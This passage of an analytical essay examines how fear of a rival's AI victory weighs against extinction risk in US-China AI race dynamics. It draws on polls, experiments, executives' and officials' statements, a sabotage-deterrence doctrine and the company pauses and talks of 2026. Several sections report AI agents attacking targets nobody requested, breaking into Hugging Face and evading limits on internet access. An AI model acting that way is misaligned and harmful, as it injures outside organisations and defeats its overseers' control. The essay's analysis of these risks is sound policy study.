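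By the earlier break-even calculation, people should choose caution if e is less than the risk of disaster added by hurrying divided by the chance of a rival's victory added by caution. Suppose someone thinks that hurrying adds 10 percentage points to the risk of disaster and that caution adds 5 to the chance that China wins. They should choose caution at any e below 2, even if they think a Chinese victory would be somewhat worse than extinction.

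An answer in favour of speed is just as ambiguous. Someone who thinks hurrying adds only 1 percentage point to the risk of disaster, while caution adds 20 points to the chance of a Chinese victory, should hurry whenever e is above 0.05.

### How wording changes the answer

America's New Majority Project ran the cleanest test of wording. It asked people the same question twice in one survey, the second time just after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 percentage points to 33%, while 50% still preferred limits. Some people may have changed their answer because they guessed what the pollster was interested in.

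In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which studies public opinion on AI, asked 1,040 Americans two questions that TIME reported. In one, 75% preferred a careful approach over being first. In the other, where moving fast would give the US a "decisive advantage" over Beijing, the cautious answer led by only 50% to 23%. This wording is unusually close to "decisive strategic advantage", but it describes an American advantage, and someone who cared little about gaining that could still fear a Chinese one.

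A Politico poll in September 2026 came closer to the full comparison. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. In the same month, the Reuters/Ipsos question produced a 50-point majority for safety. There was less agreement on caution in the Politico poll, even though its question described a far worse danger, perhaps because it also mentioned the possibility of falling behind.

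Some of those who refused to slow down may have thought extinction far worse than defeat, but expected China to build the same dangerous system anyway. Asking whether both countries should slow down together would separate these people from those who fear defeat more than extinction.

Responses also depend on the options offered. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, 63% chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation. Only 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings. The survey included no choice between safety and competition with China, so it does not show how voters would make that choice.

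### Questions about one danger at a time

Many polls cover only safety or only the rival. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, surveyed American adults and found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Roussel and colleagues cite the institute's finding that 64% of people think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They also cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction.

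The Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults conducted between 22 and 28 June 2026, also found that 43% thought it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. The earlier 43% counts people who are at least somewhat worried about an event, while Pew's counts people who attach great importance to a goal, so the match does not mean that Americans fear extinction and defeat equally. Including "somewhat important" answers would raise Pew's figure to 77%.

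A survey question about a single issue can be misleading about people's priorities. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". About 63% agreed. But when they asked another 251 Americans to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes.

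Rating both concerns on the same scale is better than asking about one alone. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a poll that did this, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. But respondents could call both very important without deciding which they would give up. Keeping AI under human control could also appeal to people who worry about AI making decisions at work and have never thought about extinction.

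Worry about AI and concern about the rival can go together, as they do among older Americans. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Pew found that 56% of people aged 65 and over thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

### Whether people judge extinction uniquely bad

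Experiments can isolate moral judgements better than most polls, because the researcher can specify the outcomes and leave out their probabilities. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), the study of Parfit's question mentioned earlier, used this approach. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and only those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then compared the difference between nobody and 80% dying with the difference between 80% and 100% dying. Participants who thought the second difference was greater judged extinction *uniquely bad*. The researchers randomly assigned other participants to versions with one change. One version replaced people with zebras, another replaced death with sterility, and a third reminded participants that survivors could rebuild and have a long future. In a "utopia" version, humanity recovers from the 80% catastrophe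 and then lives for a very long time without war, crime or depression.

The researchers ran the experiment on 1,251 British people, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students. They also tested 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows what share of those who reached the second question thought extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
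|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the distant future unless something draws their attention to it. The American result for sterility, however, was not quite statistically significant. In a separate study of 183 Americans, those who expected a better future judged extinction to be worse, but participants on average expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

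These results do not show how people would rank extinction against a rival's rule. A catastrophe that kills 80% of people and is followed by recovery resembles a terrible but temporary tyranny. A permanent tyranny could also prevent the utopia, so describing a wonderful future would make both extinction and tyranny look worse. Someone who counts only immediate deaths might put e very low because a conquest could leave most people alive.

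The same method could measure e if researchers replaced the 80% catastrophe with permanent rule by a rival. Anyone who thought the first difference greater would have an e above 0.5. Schubert and colleagues dropped everyone who did not rank extinction last, but this version would need to keep participants who ranked the rival's rule as worse than extinction, since they have an e above 1. Researchers would also need a finer question to find out whether e was below 0.39, the threshold for a stable pause between equal states in one version of Roussel and colleagues' game.

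### Asking people for a number

A survey could ask more precisely how much risk of extinction people would accept to avoid a rival's rule, and their answer would be e by definition. But the answers to a related question give reason to doubt this approach. Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became society's highest priority.

The median answer was 30% among the 185 Americans and 40% among 143 people in China. Both groups thought the actual risk was lower, at 5% and 15%. These thresholds seem very high for an event that would kill everyone, and they were easy to change. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, the researchers first asked half the participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be to deserve top priority. Asking this first cut the median threshold for human extinction from 20%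 to 9.5%.

Yet the question about the city had no detectable effect on how participants wanted to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and other social problems. They answered on a scale from −3 to 3, where higher numbers favoured preventing extinction. The average was 0.54 without the question and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

In another experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants had 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, or weighing outcomes by their probabilities. Most passed the practice questions, but they gave preventing extinction no higher priority than untrained participants did. Their median estimate of the risk was 5%, compared with 12% among the untrained.

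If one earlier question can halve people's stated threshold without changing their priorities, a survey that asked directly for e might get a precise number that had little to do with how they would act. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. Alternatively, people may have firm views about which problems matter but no practice at turning them into percentages. In that case, asking people to choose between two described outcomes would be more informative than asking them for a number.

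About 70% of participants in the Chinese sample, and 69% in the matching American sample, thought extinction within a century would be bad. But the surveys about staying ahead measured Americans' views of China, so a low e among Americans would not be evidence that Chinese citizens felt the same way about American dominance.

### What AI researchers estimate

Roussel and colleagues justify their 15% risk of catastrophe with surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, who know more than the public about the systems themselves. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to a broader group of disasters. In an earlier survey, respondents put the total chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%.

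These are estimates of how likely a disaster is, not of how it compares with a rival's victory. The broader group is also a poor match for an AI disaster in the race models. Roussel and colleagues describe it as including permanent loss of human control and the irreversible subversion of global institutions. A dictator with an obedient AI could also subvert those institutions irreversibly, so an estimate might count some human takeovers as AI disasters.

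Mixing severe and milder disasters affects e as well as the probability. Suppose the 15% consists of a 5% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of other disasters that are half as bad. The average disaster is then two-thirds as bad as extinction. If a rival's victory is a fifth as bad as extinction, e is 0.3 relative to this average, instead of 0.2. A model that combines a 15% probability with the full harm of extinction therefore exaggerates the case for a pause, unless researchers think extinction itself is 15% likely.

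### Simulated races

In a simulated race, people act as rivals instead of stating their preferences in a survey. *Intelligence Rising*, first developed in 2018, is a strategy game in which participants explore plausible futures for AI. An expert in structured interviewing questioned the game's three senior facilitators for *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), asking what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years and how running the game had changed the facilitators' own views.

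A game like this can expose moves and misunderstandings that formal models leave out, because people can bargain, bluff and misread one another. It is much weaker evidence about how often real races would end in disaster. The designers decide how dangerous AI is in the game, and one of their aims was to make participants more aware of catastrophic and existential risks. The three facilitators could compare many groups, but they were reporting impressions, not the results of a controlled experiment. The players also know they are in no real danger, so a reckless move shows little about how they would behave if extinction were possible.

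Designers could still use such a game to study the effect of enmity. They could tell some groups that the loser would have to obey the winner forever and others that the loser would only earn less money, then compare how much safety each group gave up. With enough groups and random assignment, this would test whether fear of subjugation makes people more reckless when the technical danger is the same.

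A laboratory experiment could add small real stakes. Suppose two players race for £10, the loser gets a smaller consolation prize or nothing, and both get nothing after a disaster. A consolation prize of £5 sets enmity, e, at 0.5, and no consolation prize sets it at 1. Under the original race model, when neither player knows anyone's capability and μ is 1, players who care only about their average winnings should take full precautions if the consolation prize is £5 and half precautions if there is none. The experiment could show whether people respond to enmity as the model predicts, but not how bad they think a rival's rule would be, because the experimenter decides how bad losing is by choosing the prizes.

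Language models could play the same game thousands of times at little cost. But in the donation experiment mentioned earlier, whether agents cooperated depended on which model they ran on. A simulated race might therefore end differently with a different model, even if the prizes and the risk of disaster were the same.

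## What developers and governments have said and done

Unlike survey respondents, the people who run AI companies and governments can act on their fears. But inferring their enmity (e) from their actions requires knowing what they believe. As with the poll answers, the same choice can fit a high or low e, depending on how much the actor thinks racing adds to the danger and how much it lowers the rival's chance of winning. Companies and governments rarely publish either estimate, and the pursuit of money or votes may explain their conduct just as well.

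### Fear of a rival laboratory

OpenAI's founders worried about a rival company, Google, rather than a country. Google owned DeepMind, the laboratory led by Demis Hassabis. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In September 2017, during a dispute over who would control OpenAI, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the organisation's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". He shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, but warned that the terms Musk wanted would let Musk become a dictator too. The emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

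Taken at face value, the founders' statements imply that they thought a human takeover was bad enough to justify entering the race, but not necessarily as bad as extinction. Altman also wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. If AI was coming anyway, one more laboratory might seem to add little danger, so even a mild preference about who won would be reason enough to start one. In the original race model, however, an extra competitor usually does add danger. Sutskever's warning was also a move in a negotiation in which everyone involved stood to gain power.

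Altman still worries about both outcomes. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he named two major risks: humans losing control of AI, and one person or company having too much power.

### The case for an American lead

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, that China could still get there first, and that the survival of freedom and democracy was at stake. He also argued that a lead would make AI safer, because a country one or two years ahead could spend some of that time on alignment, which a lead of one or two months wouldn't allow. If he is right, beating China reduces both dangers, so there is no need to rank them. Aschenbrenner had just founded an investment firm focused on AGI and stood to profit if people believed him, though that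 doesn't make him insincere.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar proposal that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to secure the supply of chips, gain a clear lead and use it to achieve military superiority. The coalition would then offer other countries a share of AI's benefits if they stopped competing with it. In the race models, this offer would lower a rival's enmity, but the military superiority would raise it.

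ChinaTalk asked Amodei, who had warned for years about the dangers of racing, how he could also favour limits on chip exports to China. He answered that if the two countries were neck and neck at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing the technology forward, but that a wide gap would give the leader room to be careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, in which states compete less when they find they are far apart, supports this second claim.

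By January 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also feared how democracies might use AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he wanted absolute limits on domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, and worried that autonomous weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button". It quotes him as writing that democracies should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". Someone with this worry values their own side's victory less, which lowers e unless the rival's victory also looks worse to them. Critics accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and pointed to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon.

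Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models improve, came into effect on 24 February 2026. The company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The new policy is compatible with almost any e. If a competitor would go on to build an equally dangerous system, even the slightest preference about who wins justifies carrying on. The old pledge made sense if a pause by Anthropic would lower the total risk or persuade others to stop. Anthropic may have concluded that a pause would do neither. It may also have wanted to protect its revenue, which would have led to the same policy.

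### A slower pace and a wider lead

Seven months later Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

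- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

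Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent the time on alignment, though he was not asking anyone to stop training models.

Amodei also argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He warns that those projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and that if they avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

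The first half of this argument is Tan's "saviour premium", which doesn't depend on any enmity, even though the statement sounds like high enmity. Even someone who doesn't care who rules would want to stop the more dangerous project. But Chinese developers may believe that their own systems are safer.

Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped China from evading export controls and copying American models. Amodei wants about that much extra time for safety research. If American companies used the whole lead, the two countries would reach the most dangerous stage at the same time, which he described to ChinaTalk as the worst situation. The slowdown therefore depends on holding China back, and Amodei calls for both in his essay.

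Critics attacked the proposal from opposite directions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown would suit a company in that position. Leavy (2026) states the other objection in the title, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

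Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. He objects that Amodei asserts the danger without explaining how a lead in one kind of AI becomes military domination. Drones need minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers as well as good software. He also accuses Amodei of assuming that AI might escape American control but would obey Beijing. That accusation is unfair to the passage he quotes, which mentions the alignment risks of Chinese projects before it mentions their drones.

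Whether a researcher stays at an AI company or leaves can reveal little about how bad they think extinction would be. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, quotes a reply from Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill all humans, put the chance above 10% within a decade, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he still thought the company was trying its best. The two men agreed that the danger was real and disagreed about Anthropic, so Coxon's resignation is no evidence that he thought extinction worse than Hubinger did.

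### American politicians

Vice President JD Vance came closest to comparing the two outcomes directly. In a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, he said he did not know whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous. He asked whether Americans would end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI if the United States paused and China did not. The word "enslaved" suggests a high e, but Vance was describing a pause by one side only. An American leader could share his fear and still accept a mutual pause that inspectors could verify.

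In September 2026, after the resignation and the calls for a slowdown, other Republicans were less hesitant. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* collects several of their remarks. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". That preference only requires an e above zero, because Cruz took the robots for granted and addressed only who should own them. He also left out robots that nobody controls. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that rushing safety rules into law would lose the race to China and threaten every American. He was defending his refusal to delay a recess, and he did not compare that threat with any other.

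President Donald Trump called the warnings about AI part of a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If he believed the warnings were a conspiracy, his second remark is almost no evidence about e, because someone who thinks a disaster is impossible will race for even a small advantage. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told CBS News that American officials do consider AI risky, but put competition first when they think about China.

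Trump spoke differently two months later. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes him worrying that the technology "may be too super". He was facing widespread technical outages at home, and voters of both parties had turned against building data centres without limit. Yet on the same day, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), he repeated that whoever won the race would win. His view of the risk may have changed, or only his view of the politics, but nothing suggests he minded losing any less. He also told Fox News that he would accept reasonable rules, but not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He would bear that cost of giving up the technology even if China gave it up too.

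### Chinese officials

China's leaders have also warned about losing control. Xi Jinping raised the danger in June 2026, and in July he said that AI must always remain under human control. He went on to criticise countries that put their own security above everyone else's, a veiled reference to American chip controls, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint (2026). China's internet regulator had warned in 2025 that AI might one day seek power and compete with humanity for control.

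The state security minister, Chen Yixin, set out different priorities in September. He called AI the "core engine" of a technological revolution and the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. He listed threats to Communist Party rule, critical infrastructure, data security and the military. A government that puts its own rule first resembles the realist state in Katzke and Futerman's example, whose e is 1. But Chen's job is to look for such threats, so his list may reflect his ministry's priorities more than Xi's.

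Many Chinese developers don't expect a disaster soon. Engineers told the Journal that they were months or more behind the American laboratories, which made it hard for some of them to worry about an apocalypse. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggests that Americans may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced. At Z.AI, a leading Chinese developer, the co-founder Tang Jie told employees in July that they would spend two years on AI that can improve itself. He also promised billions of dollars for what he called "extreme safety governance".

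Responding to Amodei, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, as calling the proposal an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology.

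The complaint is partly self-serving, since China wants the chip controls lifted, but it is also a reasonable reading of the proposal. Amodei wrote that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", and a slowdown on those terms would leave China permanently second.

Roussel and colleagues' game shows why this would discourage a lagging state, even one that feared extinction as much as the leader did. In the game, the weaker state breaks a pause at a lower e than an equal rival would, because the pause leaves it likely to lose.

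Smith proposes making China "properly scared" of AI. Greater fear of a disaster would lower China's e, perhaps enough to keep it from breaking a pause. But if Qian is right, Chinese developers will become frightened mainly by building more advanced systems, and by then much of the American lead will be gone. The alternative is to offer China something in return for staying behind, as Amodei suggested in 2024.

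### What the three doctrines sort

Amadori and colleagues grouped experts by whether they expect dominance by whoever first builds superintelligence, human extinction, or only the replacement of human workers. Aschenbrenner fits clearly in the dominance group, Eliezer Yudkowsky in the extinction group, and Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, in the replacement group. Others, such as Amodei, move between groups. He wrote hopeful essays in which AI transforms the economy without overturning world politics, but he also signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and has put the chance of a catastrophe, including one caused by deliberate misuse, at 10% to 25%.

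The doctrines are predictions about what will happen, so they don't show which outcome their adherents think is worse. An adherent of the dominance doctrine might think extinction a thousand times worse than Chinese rule, but consider it very unlikely. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, raised his estimate of the chance of doom from 20% in 2021 to 80% in 2023. A change like that can move someone from one doctrine to another even if their view of how bad the two outcomes are stays the same. Amadori and his co-authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and for Conjecture, an AI company, but anyone can check their classification against the statements they cite.

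They also see a danger when countries hold different doctrines. A government that expects the winner of the AI race to dominate the world might take extreme measures to stop a rival's project, which a government that sees AI as an ordinary industry would find unnecessary and provocative.

### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, tried to turn such measures into a source of stability. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence that they call mutual assured AI malfunction, and it works as follows:

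1. A state sees that a rival is close to building superintelligence. If the rival keeps control, it may dominate everyone else. If it loses control, everyone is in danger.
2. The state finds both results intolerable, so it sabotages the project. It might begin with spying and covert interference in training, go on to cyberattacks on power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres.
3. The rival expects this and does not try to gain a monopoly in the first place.

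The threat changes the payoffs in the game of racing and pausing. Suppose that winning is worth 1, a disaster −1 and a mutual pause 0, and that the risk of disaster is 10%. Racing alone is then worth 0.8, so a mutual pause collapses. Now suppose that sabotage has an 80% chance of stopping the project, and that a failed project costs its owner 0.5 in wasted money and damage. Racing alone is worth 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5, or −0.24, and the pause can hold. The cost of failure is essential. If a sabotaged project cost nothing, racing would still be worth 0.16, and the state might as well try. (These numbers are invented.)

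Fear of a rival's victory makes the threat of sabotage believable here, whereas in most of the race models it makes everyone less safe. The table gives the expected loss to a state that lets its rival build superintelligence alone, counting extinction as a loss of 1 and the absence of superintelligence as 0. Each figure is also the highest risk of a war as bad as extinction that the state should accept to stop the project for certain.

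| Enmity (e) | 10% risk of disaster | 50% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

So a state that hardly minds being dominated could still make a credible threat if it thought the rival would probably lose control.

The scheme's main weakness is that nobody knows when to strike. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, which is hard to miss, but sabotage has to come before the danger arrives, when the rival's project may still look like ordinary commercial research. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't detect a better algorithm running inside it. If AI systems begin to automate research, a rival could go from a harmless system to an unstoppable one in a few months. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that states spell out in advance which projects they would attack and how they would escalate, but a rival could then do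 everything short of what would trigger an attack.

Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium. A developer can restore a damaged model from a copy. It might also hide its work and rush to finish before the next attack, leaving less time for safety. An attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends building data centres far from cities so that fewer people would die in a strike, which reduces the danger of war but does not remove it.

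The theory also conflicts with the plan for a wide democratic lead. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if they believed American companies were close to AGI. Amodei regards a lead as time to be careful, but a larger lead may also give a rival a stronger reason to act quickly.

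Wang, who co-wrote the theory and is now Meta's chief AI officer, has since put more stress on the danger of humanity losing control of AI. In an essay published on 22 November 2026 and quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. He called for a change from the "default path", though Meta is one of the companies on it.

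### The company pauses of 2026

Some developers paused some of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused the last stage of training for its newest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent evaded limits on its internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

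Neither company waited for its rivals to promise the same. In a simple prisoner's dilemma that would be a mistake, so the pauses are some evidence that developers will give up speed when they can see a danger. The evidence is weak because a company that is months ahead of most competitors loses little by pausing for two weeks. It could lose far more through lawsuits, departing customers and new regulation if its agents broke into another organisation, so a developer with an e of 1 might also have paused.

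Short pauses also do little to change what rivals expect. Embedded evaluators could do more, because they would let one company check whether another was keeping its word, and in a trust dilemma that confidence makes restraint possible. Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. When Trump rejected a slowdown, Altman responded with a different incentive, saying the president could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

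### The dialogue between the United States and China

China announced after a summit in May 2026 that it would hold talks on AI with the United States, but the White House did not confirm it. The two governments reached a public agreement when Xi visited Washington in September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government confirmed a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

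An AI incident channel between the US and China could prevent one kind of disaster that both governments have reason to fear. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack, especially if it expected sabotage. Both governments could want a way to clear up such a misunderstanding without trusting each other's long-term intentions. But in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on.

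On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad.

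Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its summary, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, neither government put this in a written statement. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the same day, but did not say what they would require or when they would apply.

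None of this makes losing the race less bad for either side. A rule about human involvement in military decisions would reduce the risk of an accidental war, but a country could obey it and still use AI to dominate its rival. Shared testing methods could make both countries' systems safer without slowing either down. Bessent treated the race as a separate matter and told CNBC that "we must stay ahead". The new chip controls make it harder for China to catch up, so a pause would look even more like a permanent defeat.

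Experts on both countries had expected little more. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, doubts that a coordinated slowdown is the right way to approach Chinese firms and officials, and suggests starting with cybersecurity and preventing terrorist misuse. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own systems for its own security, whatever the other does. This does not require the countries to trust each other, but it covers only precautions that a country would take without any promise from its rival, and those do not include giving up a lead.

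In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that Trump felt free to talk because he was confident the United States was ahead, but he calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". By late November neither government had published the guardrails, and the leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
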